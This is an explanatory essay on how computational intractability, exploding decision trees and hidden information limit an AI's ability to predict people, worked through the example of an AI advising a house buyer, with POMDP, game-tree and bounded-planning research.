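# Why computation and missing information limit an AI's ability to model people

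## What an AI must represent to predict a person

In artificial intelligence research, modelling a person means building a procedure that takes in what the person has done so far and predicts something about them. The prediction can be their next action or something behind it, such as a goal, a belief or a plan. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of modelling methods by Albrecht and Stone (2017), defines a model this way for any "agent", meaning anything that observes and acts, such as a person, a firm or a program. A very simple procedure can meet this definition. In "fictitious play", a method Brown published in 1951, each player of a game counts how often the opponent has made each move and uses those frequencies as the probabilities of the opponent's next move. This procedure is a model of the opponent, though a poor one if the opponent's choices depend on circumstances.

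Most models of other agents help the modeller choose its own action by predicting how the others will respond. The work involves predicting actions, inferring the mental states behind them, and choosing a response. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) call a procedure that predicts actions from beliefs and goals a forward model, and one that infers beliefs and goals from actions an inverse model. An inverse model can contain a forward model. In inverse planning, for example, a system works out why someone refused an offer by using a forward model to test which motives would have led to the refusal. Choosing a response is further complicated because people change their behaviour in reaction to the system, so its designer has to consider how they will interpret the system as well as how it should interpret them. Ho and Griffiths, both cognitive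 scientists, write that engineers regularly ask them for the latest ready-to-use model of human behaviour, and that they have to reply that there isn't one.

The question has roots in psychology, game theory and planning under uncertainty. Psychologists study theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to others and use these to predict their behavior. Premack and Woodruff coined the term in 1978, when they asked whether a chimpanzee had this ability. In the standard test for children, described in the review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning*, Anne moves an object while Sally is out of the room, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Typically developing four-year-olds can answer correctly. Predicting what one person thinks about another person's thoughts comes later, and adults struggle with it too. Game theorists came to the subject mainly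 through Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), which analyzes how a player should reason without knowing what the other players want or know. In planning under uncertainty, the usual example is a robot that has a map of an office building but cannot be sure which corridor it is in.

People often confuse three claims about the limits of modelling a person: that exact modelling is intractable, that useful prediction is out of reach, and that the information a prediction needs is missing. Intractable means that no method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The three claims are independent. A seller who refuses every offer is easy to predict even if the general problem is intractable. If two sellers have behaved identically up to today but will behave differently tomorrow, no amount of computation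 on their past behaviour will distinguish them.

### A house sale

Suppose an AI advises a man who wants to buy a house listed at £400,000. There may be damp behind the plaster of the back wall, which would cost £30,000 to fix. The seller may know about the damp, and she cannot tell whether the buyer has paid for a survey. The buyer asks the AI what she will do if he offers £380,000.

Predicting a negotiation is difficult partly because there are so many possible moves. If each of two parties can accept, refuse, name another price, ask a question or stall at each turn, then three turns each allow 5⁶, or 15,625, possible sequences. This counts "name another price" as a single move, although it covers thousands of possible prices.

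The AI also does not know whether the wall is damp, what the seller's lowest price is, or whether she has another bidder. The seller herself may never have looked behind the plaster, and she may not know her own lowest price until somebody presses her.

Her beliefs about what the buyer knows also matter. If she knows of the damp and thinks the buyer has had a survey, £380,000 looks like an offer from someone who knows about the problem and still wants the house, and she might well take it. If she thinks he has had no survey, the same offer looks like ordinary haggling, with the risk that a surveyor turns up next week. Harsanyi discusses this situation, in which one player does not know whether another has learned of some event. He argues that strategy depends on which plans the other player can carry out. Only a buyer with a survey can follow the plan "£380,000 if the wall is dry, £350,000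 if it is damp".

To predict what a seller will do, an AI has to estimate what she thinks the buyer knows, and she may in turn be estimating what the buyer thinks she knows. Harsanyi called this an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" and thought it was the main reason the theory of games with incomplete information had made so little progress. Interactive partially observable Markov decision processes (I-POMDPs) are planning models that represent these layers of belief explicitly.

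### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary for describing the sale comes from research on planning. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives the definitions that most later work follows. A *state* is a description of the situation complete enough that earlier history adds nothing to the forecast of what comes next. For the house, it would include the condition of the wall, the price currently offered and whose turn it is. An *action* is anything an agent can do that affects the state or yields information, and many actions do both. The buyer's question about the wall may get an answer, and it also shows the seller that the buyer suspects something.

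A *policy* is a rule that says what to do after each possible history of observations. Part of a buyer's policy might be "Offer £380,000; if she counters above £390,000, ask about the wall; if she dodges the question, order a survey." The *horizon* is the number of steps ahead that a plan or prediction covers. A sale that must close by the end of the month has a finite horizon.

Under *partial observation*, an agent's evidence does not settle the state of the world or of other agents. The agent therefore needs a *belief*, which in this literature means a probability distribution over possible states. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that an agent cannot just act on the most likely state, because it must take account of its uncertainty to decide whether to gather more information. If the AI puts the chance of damp at 30 per cent, for example, the most likely state is a dry wall, but an adviser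 that assumed a dry wall would never recommend a survey. The standard model of one agent choosing actions on uncertain evidence is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

The last term, *type*, is Harsanyi's. A player's type is the private beliefs, preferences and abilities that affect their choices. Harsanyi treated the players as if chance had drawn each of them from a population of possible types. Each player knows their own type, and everyone knows the probabilities of the draw. The seller, for example, is treated as one draw from a population of sellers, some of whom know about damp and some of whom must move by June. This turns ignorance about the rules of the game into ignorance about an earlier chance event, which ordinary game theory can handle. It also assumes that somebody can supply the probabilities, and it is far from obvious who could do that for a particular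 seller.

### Uncertainty about the house and uncertainty about the seller

Whether the wall is damp is a fact about the environment, and whether the seller knows this is a fact about her. The formal definition in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Games* uses one set for the unknown features of the world that affect payoffs and another for the players' types. Each type includes a belief about both, so the seller's type includes what she believes about the wall and about the buyer.

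An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to represent the wall's condition and the seller's knowledge separately. Suppose the AI starts with a 30 per cent chance of damp and estimates that half of all sellers with a damp wall know about it. The chance that this seller knows of damp is then 15 per cent. If a surveyor finds damp, the wall's condition is settled, but the chance that the seller knows rises only to 50 per cent. Suppose instead that there is no survey and the buyer asks the seller. A seller who knows of damp gives an evasive answer 80 per cent of the time, and any other seller does so 10 per cent of the time. If she is evasive, Bayes' rule raises the chance that she knows of damp from 15 to about 59 per cent, and the chance that the wall is damp from 30 to about 66 per cent. Both figures depend on the assumption about how sellers behave, and if that assumption is wrong,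 so are they.

Albrecht and Stone divide the assumptions behind modelling methods in the same way, into those about the agent and those about the environment. A method may assume that the person always does the same thing in the same circumstances, that their habits stay fixed, or that the modeller already knows which factors they attend to. The assumptions about the environment that usually matter most concern what the parties can see. Chess players see the whole board, poker players can't see each other's cards, and a player in robot football may have to infer even the other players' actions from the movement of the ball. In the house sale, the AI sees every offer but doesn't hear the seller's telephone call to her estate agent. Private observations of that kind make modelling harder, because the seller can act on them and the model has to allow for whatever they might have been.

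### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A "problem" here is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions. Deciding what this buyer should offer is a single case. The corresponding problem is whether, given a full description of any negotiation, some policy earns at least a certain amount on average. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues note in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best policy is at least as hard as answering that question.

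**P** is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows like a polynomial such as n² or n³ for an input of size n. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Planning is in P when the agent can see the whole state. A problem in P can still be slow to solve, since n²⁰ is also a polynomial.

**NP** is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one. A problem is **NP-hard** if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for everything in NP. A problem is **complete** for a class if it is hard for that class and belongs to it. Albrecht and Stone note that learning another agent's behaviour as a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed list of internal conditions, is NP-complete, even when an approximate automaton would do.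 If P and NP differ, as nearly all specialists believe but nobody has proved, then every algorithm for an NP-hard problem either errs on some inputs or takes more than polynomial time on some.

**PSPACE** is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take, and the **PSPACE-complete** problems are the hardest in it. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning, which is in P when the state is fully visible, becomes PSPACE-complete when the state is only partly visible. They describe such problems as even less likely than NP-complete ones to have a polynomial-time solution. The separation of P from PSPACE is also unproved, so such a solution has not been ruled out.

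**NEXP-complete** problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. NEXP is the counterpart of NP that allows exponential time for checking a solution, and mathematicians have proved that it differs from P. Bernstein and colleagues showed that planning for a team of two or more agents, each with its own observations, is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Their agents share one goal, so the theorem does not apply directly to a buyer and a seller.

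A problem is **undecidable** if no algorithm can answer every case correctly, even with unlimited time. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* shows that planning is undecidable when the planner has only probabilistic information about the state and the horizon is infinite or indefinite. The result doesn't apply to a sale with a closing date, because its horizon is finite. Individual cases of an undecidable problem can also be solvable. For example, the Busy Beaver problem is to find how long a computing machine of a given size can run before it halts. It is undecidable in general, but researchers have solved it for two-symbol machines of up to four states.

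### Worst cases and typical cases

All of these results concern exact solutions in the worst case. They show that some inputs defeat any fast method, but not how common those inputs are. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, describes methods that work far better in practice than in the worst case. The simplex method, a procedure from the 1940s for optimising a quantity under linear constraints, routinely handles problems with millions of variables. In 1972 Klee and Minty constructed inputs that force it to take exponential time, but it stayed in wide use. Sorting data points into natural groups is NP-hard under almost any precise definition, yet simple programs routinely do it well. One explanation Roughgarden considers is that grouping is hard only when the data contain no meaningful groups, so the hard cases are ones where the answer doesn't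 matter. If people's behaviour has comparable structure, such as habits and recognisable motives, predicting them may be much easier than the theorems suggest, but whether it does is an empirical question.

Hard cases can arise even when inputs aren't contrived. Some computer scientists in the 1980s suspected that NP-complete problems were easy on average, as *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008) recounts. Then researchers generated random logical formulas of a particular kind and found hard ones clustered near a critical ratio of about 4.25 constraints per variable. There is also a limit on how accurate a fast method can be. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) explains that if a polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem erred on only polynomially many inputs of each length, P would equal NP. But there are 2ⁿ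 binary inputs of length n, so a method can err on more than polynomially many and still be right on all but a vanishing share of them. The count also gives every input equal weight, including those that would never come up in practice.

Even approximate answers can be hard to guarantee. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time algorithms cannot, or probably cannot, guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best one. A method without such a guarantee may still do well on the cases that arise.

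A broader objection is that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows as inputs get larger without limit, while real inputs have a limited size. *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice* (2026) makes this objection and urges researchers to study the cases that occur in practice. This is a fair criticism of how people use the theorems, but limited size alone doesn't make a problem easy. The same paper lists breaking AES encryption among the problems with no known efficient method, and an AES key is only 128 to 256 bits long.

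Roughgarden calls worst-case analysis a "Murphy's Law" view of data, as though someone had picked the input to defeat the algorithm, and finds it paranoid outside security applications. A negotiation falls between security and ordinary data analysis. The seller has a reason to be hard to read, so it is less safe to assume that typical cases are easy than it is when sorting data points. But she is unlikely to make herself hard to read by posing the AI a computationally hard problem, because she can more simply keep quiet about the wall. No theorem about running time covers that, because the planning results assume a complete description of the situation, including every probability, and the AI advising the buyer has no such description of her.

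## How the number of possible courses of action grows

Even if the AI had a complete description of the house sale, including the state of the wall, the seller's finances and everything she knows, the negotiation could go in a great many ways. Planners picture these as a decision tree, in which each point is a situation and each branch from it is something a person could do there.

If every point has b branches, one step gives b paths. Each path leads to another point with b branches, so two steps give b × b paths and d steps give bᵈ. When n people each choose from k options in every round, there are kⁿ possible combinations of choices per round and (kⁿ)ᵈ = kⁿᵈ possible sequences of combinations over d rounds.

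If the buyer and the seller each have five options in each of six rounds, there are 5¹² possible sequences of moves, or about 244 million. A program that checked a million a second would get through them in about four minutes. If the seller's husband and the estate agent also have five options each per round, the count rises to 5²⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, and the same program would need about 1,900 years. The exponent is the number of people times the number of rounds, so doubling either one squares the count. Doubling the options from five to ten multiplies the two-person count by only 4,096. The number of policies is larger than the number of sequences in each case.

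### Chess, Go and Diplomacy

Board games give a sense of scale because their rules fix the options. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) assumed that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. Forty such pairs give about 10¹²⁰ sequences. He calculated that a machine examining one sequence every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

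Silver, Nham and colleagues (2016), who built the Go program AlphaGo, use slightly different figures for chess, 35 options over 80 moves, and 250 options over 150 moves for Go. Diplomacy is larger still. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and all of them write orders for their armies and fleets before anyone reveals theirs. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), a player can control up to 17 units with an average of 26 valid orders each, so a player with 17 units has about 10²⁴ possible combinations of orders in one turn. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) estimated the size of the whole game tree from records of human games in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*.

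| | Joint options per step | Steps | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sale, two people | 25 | 6 | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| House sale, four people | 625 | 6 | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Chess | about 35 | about 80 | about 10¹²³ |
| Go | about 250 | about 150 | about 10³⁶⁰ |
| Diplomacy | 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ | varies | about 10⁹⁰⁰ |

Chess and Go have far fewer positions than sequences of moves, because different sequences often lead to the same position. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) estimates that there are about 10⁴⁷ positions in chess and 10¹⁷¹ in Go. A program needs to evaluate each position only once, but this saves less computation when the program is modelling people. A seller who has come down to £390,000 after a friendly exchange may respond differently from one who got there after an insulting first offer. If her memory of the talks affects what she does next, the state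 has to include that memory, and then few sequences lead to the same state.

### How game programs cut the tree down

Shannon proposed stopping the search after a few moves and estimating how good each resulting position was. His evaluation function added up the pieces, with a queen worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, then made small adjustments for weak pawns and for how many moves each side had available. The program assumed the opponent would make the reply that left the program worst off, and chose the move that gave it the highest score after that reply. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

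A program can often reach the same answer without examining every branch by using alpha-beta pruning. Suppose it has already calculated that the first move guarantees +1, and the first reply it examines for the second move scores −7. It can drop the second move, because Black's other replies could only make that move worse for White. In the best case, pruning cuts the work from about bᵈ to about bᵈᐟ², so the program can look twice as far ahead in the same time.

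Shannon favoured a program that would follow up only the plausible moves. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type A Strategy*, sorting out the implausible moves proved difficult and error-prone, while programs that searched every move to a set depth did very well from the 1970s on, thanks to alpha-beta pruning.

Shannon chose chess partly because its allowed moves and its goal are both "sharply defined". A house sale, by contrast, has no complete list of moves. The seller can take the house off the market, rent it to her nephew, offer to leave the curtains, or stop answering the phone. A program can work from a short list of likely moves, which would be good enough for many sales, but it will assign no probability to any move its designer left out.

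Evaluation is also harder than in chess. A chess program can test its scoring against the results of games, since every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Whether £385,000 with a quick completion is better than £392,000 in the autumn depends on the seller, so the AI has to learn the scoring function from her or guess it. It is also unclear where the tree should stop. The buyer and seller may renegotiate an accepted offer after a survey, and a seller who expects to stay in the village may care what the neighbours hear.

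Alpha-beta pruning also requires that one player's gain be the other's loss, which is why the program can assume that Black will choose whatever is worst for White. A sale doesn't meet this condition. The buyer and the seller disagree about the price, but both may lose if the sale falls through. An AI that expected the seller always to do what hurt the buyer most would predict her actions badly.

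### Predicting someone who looks only a few moves ahead

To advise the buyer, the AI has to predict what this seller will do, and she doesn't search the whole tree either. The textbook method for a game with nothing hidden is backward induction, which means working out what each player would choose at the last possible moves and then reasoning back to the present. *Computing Rational Decisions in Extensive Games With Limited Foresight* (Turrini, 2016) notes that this method is little help in predicting how people actually play games like chess or Go.

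Turrini's alternative gives each player a view of only part of the tree, a way of scoring the points where the view stops, and beliefs about what the other players can see. In his example, Ann moves before Charles and believes that he can see only one of his options. She therefore predicts that he will take it, even if he would prefer another option with a wider view. Turrini proves that a program can solve such games in time that grows polynomially with n, the number of histories in the tree. But n grows like bᵈ. If the buyer and the seller take turns through their six rounds, n is about 300 million, and his bound of (n log n)² comes to more than 10¹⁹ steps, ignoring constants. The method also takes as given what each player sees and how each one scores it, which the AI would have to find out about the seller.

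Psychologists have tried to measure how far ahead people look. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out that many of their standard tasks are too simple for this, because a person can explore every possible course of action. Chess is so complex that individual players' moves are hard to model. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a game of intermediate complexity, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules are quick to learn, but there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which the game is still going.

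Their model of a player scores a position by the patterns of pieces on the board, follows up the most promising line first, and drops branches that score badly. It is also built to make mistakes. Random noise is added to the scores, and some patterns are left out at each move, much as an inattentive player would miss them. In the first experiment, 40 people played one another without a time limit. The researchers fitted the model to each person separately, with about 137 moves per person, and it predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves they had held back for testing. A random guess would be right about 3 per cent of the time on an empty board, and more often as the board fills up.

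A second experiment used positions that the researchers had picked because they were hard for both the players and the model. The model correctly predicted which of two moves people would choose 58.6 per cent of the time, modestly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Van Opheusden and colleagues report that it still did better than an "oracle" that always makes an objectively correct move. A rough model of how these players think was therefore more useful for predicting their choices than knowledge of the best move.

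The fitted model also estimates planning depth, the length of the best line of play in the tree it builds. Thirty people gained about 90 points over five sessions on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. They found the same growth in depth among 1,000 users of a mobile app. In another experiment, people planned deeper with 20 seconds per move than with 5, but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

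The best-fitting depth for most people was four to six moves, but this figure is less certain than the finding that depth grows with practice. It is higher than earlier studies found or players report, and it falls if the model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change. The later moves in a plan are also vaguer than the first few. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023), a commentary on the study, discusses an older dispute over whether experts are better mainly because they search further or because they recognise patterns. The two may be connected, since van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts who take in the board faster have time to look at more positions.

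People playing a game for the first time seem to look far fewer moves ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) devised 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants. In one experiment, 302 people played some of these games once each, making 9,892 moves. One model looks one move ahead and scores how much the move helps the player or blocks the opponent. It gave the participants' moves a higher probability than a model that searches about five moves deep. It was the best of three models for most players and for 37 of the 41 games tested, and it ran about 700 times faster than the deeper model. The deeper model also uses a more elaborate scoring function, so search depth may not explain the whole difference. Late in a game, when fewer moves remained, models that looked further ahead did about as well.

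A person who looks only one move ahead takes little computation to simulate, so the enormous trees matter much less than the formulas suggest. But the AI has to know how far ahead the person looks, and that varies even for one person. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's first plans for a set of puzzles with those of planners that looked from one to eight steps ahead. At each level of difficulty, the planner that best matched people looked just far enough ahead for the puzzle. The seller may be selling a house for the first time in twenty years while her agent does it every week, so the two may look different distances ahead. She may also think further ahead about the price than about the moving date.

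All these games also have fixed rules and a board that both players can see. Wei Ji Ma, who worked on the four-in-a-row study, said in a university release carried by Medical Xpress (2023) that it was crucial to connect planning in the laboratory to planning in real life.

### Inferring how much someone has thought

If the AI can't ask how far ahead a person looks, it can try to infer this from what they do. The usual model of imperfect choice makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), so every option has some chance of being chosen and better options have a higher chance. Someone with a large β nearly always picks the best option, while someone with a small β chooses almost at random. The model doesn't account for how hard it is to find a good option.

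*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) uses a maze to show why that matters. A walker prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find. In another maze, the best route to the orange star isn't any longer but takes more searching to find, and the walker goes to the blue star. A model in which the walker sees only a few steps ahead can explain the change, but the usual model can't, because the value of each star hasn't changed.

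The same problem arises with the seller. If she takes £380,000 straight away, she may want a quick sale, or she may not have thought of waiting for a second bidder. If she hadn't, an AI that assumed she had considered every option would overestimate how much she cares about speed, and would predict her choice wrongly the next time waiting was an obvious option.

Jacob and colleagues treat the amount of search as a hidden quantity, which they call a latent inference budget. Their method predicts what a person would do with each possible budget, then averages the predictions, weighted by the probability of each budget. It fits these probabilities to the observed behaviour. Many search methods improve their answer step by step, so a program can run one search up to the largest budget and record the answers for smaller budgets along the way. This takes much less computation than running a separate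 search for every budget.

The method did best on simulated walkers in a maze with five exits. It predicted 44 per cent of their moves, compared with 20 per cent for the usual model, and recovered their true budgets almost exactly. This was an easy test of whether it could infer budgets, because the walkers chose their moves by the same procedure the method assumed. In a game where real people described colours to a partner, inferring the budget made almost no difference to accuracy.

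In chess, inferring how much players search improved predictions only slightly. The researchers first trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves to imitate what people play, then fitted the search budgets to about 75,000 moves labelled with players' ratings and time limits. The network alone predicted 42.06 per cent of moves. Adding a search of fixed size raised this to 43.64 per cent, and inferring a budget for each band of player ratings raised it to 44.17 per cent. Nearly all the accuracy therefore came from imitating what players usually do, and inferring the budgets added about half a percentage point over assuming that everyone searches equally. The inferred budgets did make sense, since they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed.

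Some of the moves the model missed may be impossible to predict, because a person doesn't always make the same move in the same position. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy that this variation allows. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* tries to estimate it for four-in-a-row by training neural networks on a very large set of games. Without such an estimate for chess, we can't tell how close 44 per cent is to the ceiling.

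Jacob and colleagues also fitted their chess budgets to groups of players with similar ratings or time limits. The four-in-a-row study fitted individuals, but it had more than a hundred moves from each. The AI advising the buyer may see three or four offers from the seller before it has to make a prediction. It could start from what similar sellers usually do, but sellers aren't rated as chess players are, so it would have to guess her group from clues such as whether she has sold a house before.

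## What hidden facts add to the problem

In chess and four-in-a-row, both players can see the whole position, but the AI advising the buyer can't see whether the wall is damp. To describe a planning problem of this kind as a POMDP, Kaelbling and colleagues use six parts:

- S, the set of possible states, such as "damp wall, £380,000 offered, seller to reply".
- A, the set of actions, such as raising the offer or ordering a survey.
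- T, the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R, the reward function. R(s, a) is the immediate gain or loss from taking action a in state s.
- O, the set of observations, such as "the surveyor reports damp".
- Z, the observation function. Z(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

The agent never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief b, which gives each state s a probability b(s), and after each action and observation it replaces b with a new belief b′:

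b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action but before the observation. Multiplying by Z gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the results add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. When the robot tries to move east, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time and otherwise goes west, but it stays put if a wall is in the way. At first it is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary squares. It tries to go east and doesn't see the goal, so it now assigns the four squares probabilities of 10, 45, 0 and 45 per cent. After a second attempt with the same result, the probabilities are about 10, 16, 0 and 74 per cent.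 The robot learns from not seeing the goal because it would probably have reached it from the second square.

If the model is correct, the belief contains everything in the robot's history that matters for its future, so the robot doesn't need to store how it arrived at 74 per cent.

### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a reward of 10 is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time.

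Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, then hears a growl from the left. Its belief rises to 0.85. If a second growl also comes from the left, Bayes' rule gives 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If the second growl comes from the right, the two cancel and the belief returns to 0.5.

If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) on average, or 110p − 100. Listening earns −1. So when the agent has one action left, opening that door is better than listening only if p is above 0.9.

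| Growls heard, all from the left | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Average reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 |

One growl isn't enough to justify opening a door, so an agent with time for only two actions gains nothing from the first growl. With three actions, it can listen twice. If both growls seem to come from behind the same door, it opens the other one, and if not, it listens again. This plan earns about 2.7 on average. The value of a piece of information can therefore depend on whether the agent has time to collect more.

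In the full version of the problem, the game restarts with a randomly placed tiger each time the agent opens a door. Over a long run, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. If the agent hears correctly only 65 per cent of the time, it should wait for a difference of five, which takes more memory to track.

Surveying the house, like listening for a tiger, is a way to gather information before deciding. A survey is expensive but accurate. Asking the seller about the wall is cheaper but less reliable, and unlike listening, it also alerts her to the buyer's concern.

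### Too many states and too many histories

Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts about the house and its owner allow 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possible states, and each additional fact doubles that number. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality. A belief assigns a probability to every state, and a complete transition table for a single action has 2⁴⁰ entries, about a trillion.

If the facts stayed independent, the AI could store twenty probabilities instead of a million, but evidence can make independent facts depend on one another. Suppose the seller dodges a question about the condition of the house, which she might do because of damp or a bad roof. Both are now more likely. If a surveyor then finds damp, that explains her evasiveness, and the bad roof becomes less likely again. The AI therefore has to keep track of how the two facts are connected, not just a separate probability for each.

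Planners can avoid some of this work when the problem has structure. *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes* uses Bayesian networks to record which facts directly affect which others, so the planner can ignore irrelevant distinctions. If the colour of the front door affects neither the price nor what anyone does, the planner doesn't need separate states for red and blue doors.

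The number of possible policies also grows, even when there are few states. A policy for h steps is a tree that specifies one action at the start, one for each possible first observation, one for each possible pair of observations, and so on. If |O| is the number of possible observations, the tree has 1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ʰ⁻¹ decision points. Multiplying this sum by |O| and subtracting the original leaves |O|ʰ − 1, so the sum equals (|O|ʰ − 1)/(|O| − 1). Each decision point can have any of |A| actions, which makes the number of policies

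|A|^((|O|ʰ − 1)/(|O| − 1))

The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, which gives 27 policies for two steps, 2,187 for three and 14,348,907 for four. If the buyer has five options in each of six rounds and the seller has five possible replies, the buyer has about 10²⁷³⁰ policies.

A planner has less work to do than these numbers suggest, because it doesn't have to check policies one by one. It can work backwards through the possible histories of actions and observations, finding the best action at each point. There are (|A| × |O|)ʰ histories, which is 1,296 for the four-step tiger problem and about 244 million for the sale. Many policies are also unnecessary. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the tiger problem needs only five of the 27 two-step policies, because at every belief one of the five does at least as well as any of the others.

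Still, the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, which is called the curse of history. A chess program can merge histories that lead to the same position. When the state is hidden, a planner can merge them only if they lead to the same belief. This happens often in the tiger problem, where ten growls can come in 1,024 sequences but produce only 11 different beliefs, because only the number from each side matters. In a richer problem, nearly every history may lead to a different belief.

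### What the complexity results apply to

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finite-horizon planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. Given a complete description of the POMDP, a horizon shorter than the number of states, and a target reward, the problem is to decide whether any policy earns at least the target on average. A program can do this with a polynomial amount of memory by going through the histories one branch at a time and storing only the current branch, but going through them all may take exponential time.

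An agent can only follow a policy that it can store, but planning remains hard even when the search is limited to small policies. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE. Even calculating the average reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, a class of problems that amount to asking whether more than half of an exponentially large set of cases have some property.

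Madani, Hanks and Condon remove the limit on plan length in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. They prove that, given a complete description of a planning problem and a probability, it is undecidable whether any plan succeeds with more than that probability. They prove the same for several questions about infinite-horizon POMDPs, including whether a policy can exceed a given total reward when later rewards count for less.

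The problem can be undecidable even with very few states. Rote's *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* studies machines equivalent to a POMDP in which the agent observes nothing. Seven states and four actions are enough to make it undecidable whether some sequence of actions raises the chance of ending in a particular state above 1/7. The proof encodes strings of symbols in the digits of the probabilities, so the answer can depend on a difference that shrinks exponentially as the sequence gets longer, which is far more precision than people need for decisions like buying a house.

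An approximate answer is easier to get if later rewards count for less. Suppose each step can earn or lose at most £100 and each reward counts 5 per cent less than the one before. Everything after the first 149 steps is worth less than £1 in total, so a planner can ignore it. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a long enough finite horizon can approximate the infinite one as closely as desired. But 149 steps is still far too many to search exhaustively. Madani and colleagues show that without discounting, even approximation can be undecidable.

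### How planners cope with large problems

Despite these results, approximate planners solve many large POMDPs. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* describes methods that reduce the work by planning only for a selected set of beliefs. A planner can find these beliefs by simulating what might happen and recording the ones that come up. It then keeps the best plan it can calculate for each belief and discards the other plans. With 500 beliefs, it keeps at most 500 plans at each step, however far ahead it looks.

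This works when the selected beliefs are close to the ones the agent will have, because a plan that is good for one belief is usually good for similar ones. In the tiger problem, for example, changing the belief by one percentage point changes the average reward for opening a door by only 1.1. An early point-based planner handled a game of laser tag in which a robot has to find a hidden opponent who moves according to fixed probabilities.

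Other planners wait until the agent has to act, plan only from its current belief, and plan again after the next observation. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes methods that focus on future beliefs that are likely to occur and whose value is still very uncertain, because this most quickly reduces the possible error in the chosen action. It also discusses combining this with a rough plan made in advance, which lets the designer trade solution quality against computing time.

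A planner can use sampling to avoid listing every state. It draws a possible state from its belief, simulates what would happen after an action, and repeats this many times. Ten thousand independent simulations are usually enough to estimate the probability of an outcome to within one percentage point, whether there are a hundred states or a trillion. POMCP, a sampling planner from 2010, played a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, in which the player sees only part of the maze.

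Sampling reduces the curse of history but doesn't remove it, because the planner still has to choose which actions to simulate and how far ahead to go. Sampling works best when a few steps are enough to tell good actions from bad ones. It can also miss rare but important possibilities. If one seller in 100,000 has a legal problem that would make the purchase a disaster, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 simulated sellers won't include one.

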